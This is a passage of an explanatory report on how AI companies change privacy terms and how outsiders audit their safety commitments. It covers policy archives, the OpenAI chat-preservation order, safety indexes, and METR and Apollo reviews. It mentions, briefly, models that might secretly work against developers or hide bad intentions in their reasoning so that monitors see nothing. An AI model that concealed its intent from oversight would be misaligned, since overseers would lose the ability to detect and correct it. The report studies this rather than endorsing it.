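Tao and colleagues compared the dates of the edits with those of 18 events, such as product launches and regulators' decisions. Companies often revised their policies around the time of a launch but took longer to respond to regulators. OpenAI, for example, added explanations of its legal basis and its use of data for training a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. The team treats these matches as correlations, which is sensible because a company that edits its policy every few months will sometimes do so near a major event by chance.

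Companies also move text between documents. In February 2025 xAI moved its section on European privacy rights into a separate addendum. The move looks like a deletion in a redline of the main policy, so a reader has to check the related documents before concluding that a company has dropped a promise.

### How an archive detects an edit

Open Terms Archive, the project that recorded Anthropic's 2025 change, records the terms of online services several times a day rather than twice a year, according to its *Impact model*. The project's *Main concepts* explains how its software avoids flagging trivial changes. The software saves a snapshot of the page and extracts the terms, leaving out advertisements, pictures and navigation links. It then filters out details that change constantly, such as tracking codes inside links. If the remaining text differs from the last recorded version, it records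 a new one. The archive keeps the original snapshots, so it can correct the record if the software extracted the wrong part of the page.

Anyone can open the public folder for a service, choose a document and look through its history. The software only finds differences, so a person has to decide whether they matter. In a note on the Claude policy, Wheeler pointed out two changes that were easy to overlook beside the new rule on training. Anthropic had added device location to the data it collects automatically, and it could still process conversations flagged for safety review even if the user had opted out.

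Automated trackers can also report changes that probably never happened. ConductAtlas (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had removed statements about receiving data from advertisers and about users' control over personalised ads. But the same entry shows that the title changed from "US privacy policy" to "Privacy policy" and that the new text refers to an addendum for South Korea. The tracker may have loaded the version for a different region, in which case OpenAI had not removed anything from its US policy.

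### The Stanford comparison

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared companies at a single date. The Stanford researchers chose six US developers that belong to an industry group for leading AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links to documents about its chatbot, and opened an account to find any others. They sorted the contents of 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and checked one another's work.

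They concluded that, after Anthropic's change that August, all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI appeared to keep chats indefinitely, and the other three kept at least some of them indefinitely. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats, although Google did so only if teenagers opted in. Business customers were generally exempt from training unless they agreed to it, while consumers had to opt out through a settings menu.

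Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside the chatbot, which said that Amazon might use conversations to improve its AI models. Where a company wrote that it "may" use chats, the researchers generally assumed that it did. That assumption is reasonable for a cautious user, but the study is stronger evidence of what companies allow themselves to do than of what they actually do.

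King and colleagues also found that most companies put important details outside their main policies. The researchers had to read six documents to work out OpenAI's practices. A watchdog that archived only the main policy could therefore miss a change to a help page that affected users just as much.

### Three changes to the rules on training

The table compares three changes that let a company train its models on more data or use data for more kinds of model.

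| | Google | Anthropic | GitHub Copilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | July 1, 2023 | Announced August 28, 2025 | Announced March 25, 2026, effective April 24 |
| Old term | May use public information to train "language models" | Trains on consumer chats only if users opt in; keeps them for 30 days | No training on Copilot users' data |
| New term | May use public information to train "AI models", including for Bard and Cloud AI | Trains unless users opt out; if they do not, keeps chats for five years | Trains on individual users' prompts, outputs and code snippets unless they opt out |
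| Notice | New policy online, with a version showing the changes | Email and pop-up | Public announcement 30 days ahead |
| Choice | No opt-out reported | A setting that starts switched on | An opt-out; earlier opt-outs still count |
| Data already collected or public | Included | Included only if the user resumes an old chat | Not included |

Google made the smallest edit. Tech Newsday's *Google scrapes public data to train AI* (2023) cites a VPNOverview report that Google replaced "language models" with "AI models", and quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the update "simply clarifies that newer services like Bard are also included". For Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, the change was a clarification, because Bard ran on a language model and the old wording already covered it. But "AI models" also covers systems such as image generators, so the new wording was broader too.

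Tech.co's *Google Could Use Your Data to Train Its AI Models* points out that Google's privacy policy covered public information going back decades. Some of that information presumably came from people who had never used Google and had no reason to read the policy. Thurrott's *Google’s New Privacy Policy Confirms AI Data Scraping* gives Google some credit for publishing a version that marks the changes, which at least let journalists find them within days.

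Anthropic made a much larger change and gave users much more notice. It would now train on users' chats unless they changed a setting. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used", although users already had that choice.

Existing users had to respond to a pop-up to keep using Claude, so they could hardly miss it, but they could click through without reading it. According to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, which was already on. A user who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch would therefore have agreed to training and five years of storage.

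The deadline for choosing seems to have moved. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note from mid-September, gives it as September 28. Anthropic's announcement is still dated August 28 but now gives the deadline as October 8, with no note of a correction. An extension would have helped users, but the unmarked edit is a good reason to archive announcements as well as policies.

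Anthropic applied the new terms only to new or resumed conversations. Reopening a January chat to ask one more question would apparently bring the whole chat under the new terms. A user who regretted agreeing could delete a conversation or change the setting to keep chats out of future training, but Anthropic could not withdraw data it had already used for training.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, made a similar change to its Copilot coding assistant. According to Classmethod's *I checked the settings*, GitHub had previously said it did not train on Copilot data from any plan. GitHub gave users a month's notice in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) and kept the preferences of those who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement. It said it would not train on code stored in private projects, but might train on snippets that Copilot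 handles while someone works on those projects.

GitHub said it had moved its rules on staff access to private projects from the privacy statement to the terms of service, and called this "a consolidation, not a change". The explanation is useful because comparing versions of the privacy statement alone would show only that the rules had been removed. The move may also make the rules easier to enforce, because they are now part of a contract.

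Anthropic and GitHub mostly left older data alone, so they avoided the kind of retroactive change that the FTC has called unfair. But when Meta began training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in May 2025, it included old posts as well as new ones, according to Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025).

The same question arises when a company uses old conversations for a new purpose other than training. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and PPC Land reports that OpenAI's privacy policy lists past chats and ChatGPT's memory among the data used to personalise them. If "past chats" includes those from before the test, the policy covers conversations people had when ChatGPT carried no ads.

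### A court order that stopped deletion

In 2025 a court order required OpenAI to keep many chats that its users had deleted, and a comparison of policy versions would not have revealed this. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On May 13 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve output it would normally have erased. She wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

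Willison (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered even temporary chats. OpenAI explained in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the order affected users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as many developers who used its models in their own products. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or developers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data at all.

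OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise had an exception for legal reasons, so the company did not break its wording. The promise still failed for users who relied on it. Someone who deleted a conversation about an illness on May 20 would have seen it disappear from their account as usual. OpenAI published its explanation on June 5, more than three weeks after the court order.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and appealed to the district judge, arguing that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. The two sides reached an agreement, which Wang approved on October 9. OpenAI no longer had to preserve chats that users deleted from September 26 onward. It still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Willison (2025) adds in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that OpenAI had to preserve data from accounts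 that the Times had flagged.

On October 22 OpenAI said it was still storing some April to September user data, which only a small legal and security team could access. It had not given this data to the Times or the court. So the order no longer applied to new deletions, but some people's deleted chats were still on OpenAI's servers months after the 30-day deletion period had ended.

A company cannot promise to disobey a court, so any promise to delete users' data needs an exception for court orders. The company could still promise to tell affected users within a few days if an order stops it from deleting their data, unless the court forbids telling them, and it would be easy to check whether the company kept that promise.

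### Whether people read policies

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 students to sign up. The students could agree to its privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. The policy should have taken about half an hour to read, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds. Everyone had to view the terms of service, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Those terms let NameDrop share data with the US National Security Agency and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. 93% of the students accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

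*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) describes a similar experiment the researchers ran in June 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, which allowed NameDrop to switch on a user's camera or microphone at any moment, and 83.4% accepted terms that required a kidney or another "redundant organ".

The participants thought they were reviewing a website before its launch, and at least the older group knew they could delete their accounts afterwards, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a real service. But people are not very careful with real services either. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites, in which fewer than 0.2% opened the terms of service.

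They also cite an experiment which suggests that the way a policy is presented affects whether people look at it. Nearly 80% of people who saw only a link and a checkbox agreed without opening the policy, whereas people who saw a 451-word statement on the screen spent close to a minute looking at it.

Users appear more attentive in surveys. In a 2019 survey, 65% of Americans over 50 said they read privacy policies. Participants in *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) were franker, rating how often they accept terms before reading them at an average of 7.06 out of 10. They also rated how likely they were to act on a worrying policy at 6.84, which suggests that some people would respond if they knew what a policy contained. However, people who overstate how much they read may also overstate how likely they are to act.

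### Whether people notice changes

These experiments tested people who were joining a service, so they do not show whether existing users notice when a company changes its terms. The best recent evidence comes from Meta's decision to train AI on Europeans' posts. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had said it would notify users before the May 27 start date and give them a link to an opt-out form. About a month later, Gallup surveyed 1,000 Meta users in Germany for the privacy campaign group noyb. noyb (2025) reported that 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, only 21% remembered Meta telling them.

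noyb opposed the training and was considering a class action, so it had an interest in low numbers. It also claimed that Meta "made sure" that fewer than half of users saw the warnings, which the survey cannot show, because people forget notices they have seen. Its estimate that 68.5 million people in the EU never heard of the change assumes that the rest of the EU resembles Germany. Still, the survey took place soon after a widely reported change, and it is hard to believe that most people would remember a routine update better.

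Publication alone is supposed to protect users because anyone who dislikes a policy can opt out or leave. This works only if users learn of a change in time, understand it and have an acceptable alternative. The evidence on the first two points is discouraging. Tao and colleagues found that AI companies' privacy policies average 3,346 words and that about three-quarters of their sentences contain a vague word such as "might". Reading every version of OpenAI's main policy from 2021 to mid-2025 would have taken about four hours, which is manageable for one company but not for the dozens of services most people use.

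Few users seem to opt out, either. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which 7% had opted out of training. It is risky to assume that the rest approved, because only 7% of the German users in noyb's survey wanted Meta to train on their data. The two groups used different products in different circumstances, though, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Publication does help users indirectly. In the German survey, 73% had heard of Meta's plans, far more than remembered either of the company's notices, so many had probably learned about the plans from the news or other people. Journalists and campaigners can tell the public about a change only if they can see the text, which is a good reason to require publication. But they cannot cover every edit, and a smaller company's change might get no coverage.

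Even a user who hears about a change in time may have little choice. According to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, opting out does not usually apply to chats a company already has. Meta gives its US users no way to opt out of training, so those who object can only stop using Meta AI.

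## Outside scoring of whether commitments are kept

Few users notice when a company changes a policy, and even fewer could check whether the company follows it. Researchers and campaign groups try to do this for them, usually by turning a company's commitments into questions and scoring the answers. Most can use only what companies publish. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let some outside reviewers see internal records, on terms the companies largely controlled.

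### How a pledge becomes a score

A sentence in a pledge often contains several promises, so a scorer starts by splitting it into separate items. The scorer then decides what counts as evidence, for example whether to accept news reports or only the company's own documents. Ideally two people grade each item independently, because frequent disagreement is a sign that the item is too vague. The company should then get a chance to respond, since it may have evidence the scorers missed.

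*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments. It split one sentence of the commitments, which covers "empowering trust and safety teams", safety research, privacy and the protection of children, into four yes-or-no items.

For the item on trust and safety teams, a company passed if its documents identified such a team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers separately looked for evidence in material the company had published by the end of 2024, and each had to support their score with a source and a quotation. If they disagreed, the whole research team discussed the item and agreed on a final score.

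Google and Inflection passed this item. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch checks and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed it and lost 3.3 percentage points, because each item was worth a thirtieth of the total.

A zero meant only that the researchers had not found enough public evidence. OpenAI, for example, may have had a powerful trust and safety team that it did not describe. The researchers published their reasons and references for every score, so a company that disagreed could see what it would need to show.

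The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, surveys companies before grading them and includes their responses in its assessment. In its 2025 answers, which the institute published, OpenAI named the outside groups that had tested its o3 model. It also acknowledged that it had final say over how its system cards, the reports that accompany its models, described that testing. The survey produced useful information that a search of public documents might have missed, although the institute still had to trust OpenAI's answers.

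### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 items and scored each of the 16 companies on every item. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed in 2024, came last with 13.3%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores, since three companies met two of the three items and at most two others met one. The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for letting outsiders report vulnerabilities. This is more surprising, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has good reason to publicize those rewards.

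No company earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The others did not necessarily care less about their promises. Some largely do not develop models, so a commitment to guard model weights suited them poorly. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model, although the July 2023 commitments did not cover models behind the industry frontier. An early signatory such as Inflection could therefore argue that some of its zeros were for promises that never applied to its model.

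The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people assigning points at random at the study's average rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which supports their recommendation that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also recommend that companies report their progress, for instance six months after signing.

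### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than commitments. The July 2026 edition, the fourth since November 2024, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area against absolute standards, weighting the indicators as they saw fit.

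The Future of Life Institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or some gave an A and others an F. The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas, from the institute's two-page summary.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
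| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by 0.02 points on the usual American scale, where a C+ starts at 2.3.

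The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous limits. In some cases the companies had made the pledge depend on what competitors did, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put this finding in its headline. But none of the six grades separately measures whether a company has weakened or abandoned its pledges. The grades rate a company's safety practices as a whole, so a company could keep every promise and still get an F.

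eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades also do not show how safely a company's models behave in use. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers. The experts could not have known about the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI disclosed later in July, but the hack is a good reason not to treat a high grade for assessing risks as proof that a company controls them.

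### Trackers of the Seoul pledges

The Seoul pledges called for signatories to publish a safety framework by February 2025, so anyone could check whether they had met the deadline. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies with a published policy, including xAI, which had published only a draft. Signatories without a published policy included 01.AI and Inflection.

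The Midas Project set a harder test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which examined whether companies had met every component of the pledge. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the sixteen original signatories had not, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. METR still listed Meta and xAI as having frameworks, because it was listing documents, whereas the Midas Project was judging their contents. Companies can easily dispute such judgments, for example by arguing that a loosely worded risk threshold is still a threshold.

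### What the scores leave out

Public evidence is a better measure of what companies disclose than of what they do. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the White House signatories had not promised to publish proof of their compliance. Publishing too much about model-weight security could help a thief. Anthropic's web page on how it meets its voluntary commitments names the British and American government institutes that have tested its models. A company whose models had undergone the same testing could score zero if it didn't mention the testing publicly.

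The opposite error is more worrying, where a scorer relies on a company's good description of a safeguard and awards the point even though the company failed to use it. For example, nobody scoring Anthropic's public documents could have found the gap in its bioweapon filters before the August risk report. The three leading companies in the AI Safety Index all got their best grade for information sharing, which suggests that disclosure helps a company's overall grade even when its practices are weaker.

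Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps that fitted a commitment even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose this rule to treat companies consistently, and they acknowledged its drawback. A high score therefore shows that a company took many relevant steps, but does not rule out that it also broke a promise.

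A scorer's priorities also affect the result. When the Future of Life Institute released its July 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, said the findings showed that self-regulation was not working and that binding safety standards were the only solution. The 2026 edition criticises companies' military work and advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their safety commitments. These are reasonable concerns, but someone who supports military uses of AI, or who thinks existential risk is remote, would choose different indicators and weights.

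Other scorers have reached similar conclusions about which companies lead. A newsletter from the Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI, which rated the risk management of twelve companies in 2025, also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Wang and colleagues ranked the same two companies highest, but in the opposite order. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking is an accident of one rubric, but it is weaker confirmation than three separate investigations would provide because the scorers drew on much of the same published material.

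Scores for keeping promises can also reward companies that promise very little. The invented chatbot company breaks its commitment if it sets a limit of 20% and then releases a model scoring 35%, but a competitor that set no limit could release the same model without breaking any commitment. Similarly, the White House commitment on watermarking had the highest average score, 92.2%, but many companies passed because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The average among the eight companies that did make them was 83.9%.

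The AI Safety Index avoids this problem by using absolute standards, which is why DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for their safety frameworks. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- without publishing a framework. The institute explains that their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation, so they are better evidence of what the government requires than of the companies' own commitments.

### Outside reviews under Anthropic's policy

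A reviewer who can read internal documents does not have to rely on a company's public statements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require outside reviews of risk reports. The RSP also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company has followed the policy's procedures. This yearly review comes closer to testing whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, but it is narrow, because a reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time without deciding whether its conclusions were right.

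METR has reviewed the conclusions of several risk reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted text and described what Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. Describing the redactions gives readers some protection against a company that withholds embarrassing evidence by calling it confidential.

The reviews can also contradict the company. In May, METR (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research. Based only on the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk. METR published an original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the updated review anticipated.

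The August report led to a smaller disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, five days before Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had the right to redact the review, so it must have read it before publication, but the timing does not show whether METR influenced the decision.

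### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside testers used to see much less. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it remote access to the model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six team members have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent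 chez Anthropic*, adds that the six are walled off from their METR colleagues.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms seem to be a concession by Anthropic. According to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

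The first big test came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

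For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had described in October. METR may have carried out the work on different terms. Either way, readers had to trust METR's judgement on the evidence that mattered most. They at least knew this, because METR did not need Anthropic's approval to mention the redactions.

Readers' trust also depends on who pays the reviewer. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic also uses Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally. Accenture can survive without Anthropic, but it still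 has more to lose from a critical report than METR does.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four "embedded assessors", whose access is more limited. The table compares their terms with those of two evaluators at Anthropic.

| Reviewer and company | What the reviewer can examine | Limits on publication |
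| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, apart from the excluded categories | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for signs that models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
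| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

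OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

The rules on talking to staff are especially restrictive. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI, but OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

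OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These points are a fair answer to complaints about the pilot's small scale, but they do not explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they needed to negotiate at all.

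Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come largely from the announcements themselves. The article also reports that two METR staff and another researcher had too little time when they investigated the Hugging Face hack at OpenAI over six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

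A more basic gap in the pilot, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might discover that a model is deceiving its developers, which would be extremely valuable, but its agreement does not cover whether OpenAI met the requirements of its Preparedness Framework before a release. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme, partly because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and partly because he considers the assessors credible.

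### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies have also promised the US government that they will let outsiders check their work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic says it pledged to work with independent "auditors or evaluators". OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, and presents its four embedded assessors as part of how it will comply, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

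An auditor of safety controls could fill the gap in OpenAI's pilot by checking whether a company ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results. But the accord is voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI also hire their own reviewers, although Anthropic's RSP at least requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve them when it orders a review. A company that chooses its own auditor can avoid a demanding one, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

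Auditors also need definite claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control. This is a strong objection to asking auditors to certify that a model is safe. It matters less for procedural promises, such as testing a model before release or publishing a report on time, because auditors can check these without settling how dangerous the model is.

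Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies must hire their auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If both deadlines hold, the companies could choose their auditors a month before the standards are set.

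## Company self-reports and staff reporting channels

An outside auditor can check only what it knows to ask about. When a company skips a test or misses a deadline, the public usually finds out because the company admits it or someone who works there reports it.

### Anthropic's four shortfalls

The review that led to version 2.0 of the RSP found four small breaches of version 1.0. In October 2024 Anthropic explained each one and what it had done about it.

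| What happened | Anthropic's explanation | What Anthropic did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month interval ended | The extra time produced better tests | Clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it to six months |
| It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, without updating the policy | The new tasks were a better measure, and the policy was ambiguous about whether it needed updating | Removed the ambiguity |
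| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | The risk of badly underestimating the models was low | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| It had not designed the tests in one field to establish a sixfold safety buffer | Existing techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence | Replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates |

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capabilities. Testers might let it attempt a task many times and keep the best answer, or ask it to reason step by step. Without these techniques, they can underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do. This makes the third shortfall more worrying than the missed deadline, because a model could cross a danger threshold without anyone noticing.

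Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking whether it followed them. The need for better tracking is hard to object to, but almost any company that broke a rule would like to conclude that its rules should be more flexible.

### When relaxing a rule is justified

Moving the deadline from three months to six weakened Anthropic's commitment, whatever the motive. But the company may also have learned something. It helps to ask whether the reason for the change would have been a good one even if Anthropic had met the deadline, and whether the new rule still guards against the same danger.

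Anthropic's reason for the change holds up fairly well, because the rushed testing described in its changelog could have been a problem even if the teams had finished on time. But the change seems larger than the failure required. A two-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay, and Anthropic could have kept a quick check every three months alongside a full one every six.

Anthropic still had to run new tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The longer interval therefore mattered mostly for models that improved through later training without such an increase.

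The buffer is a harder case. If nobody could reliably measure the margin between a model and the next threshold, keeping the rule would have meant either breaking it repeatedly or claiming a precision the tests lacked. Dropping it was honest, but an outsider cannot easily show that a company has failed to provide an "informal estimate". Anthropic still described a precise buffer as a goal, but no longer committed to it.

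Anthropic responded to the elicitation gaps by changing its conduct, as one would hope. The same revision replaced a requirement to use 1% of computing power for elicitation with a general duty to match the effort expected of attackers. The new duty could be stricter, but only if Anthropic estimates that effort realistically.

### Corrections prompted by outside questions

A company can also misreport its own conduct in good faith. In an example from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about Claude Opus 4, including that training had not pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. If training had done this, anyone monitoring that reasoning might see nothing wrong.

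Anthropic first indicated that the pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. The company revised parts of its risk report and later published more about the problem. The first answer may have been sincere, but it would probably have gone uncorrected if METR had not followed up.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring.

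OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 was a more serious admission than Anthropic's 2024 list. But unlike that list, which started from the company's commitments, the disclosure started from an incident and does not by itself show which commitments, if any, OpenAI broke.

### How Anthropic's staff channel works

Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of the RSP in December 2025. In March 2026 it posted an updated version, which it had released internally the month before. Together with the governance rules in the current RSP, it works roughly like this:

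1. An employee who suspects a breach can make an informal inquiry first, an option that the 2026 update added.
2. The employee can then file a report, either anonymously or by name.
3. The employee has a choice of recipients. They include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.
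4. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct the problem if it substantiates the report, and document its findings.
5. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly.

In that last case, Anthropic "may" also notify the public, so it could confirm a serious breach and tell nobody outside the company without violating this part of the RSP.

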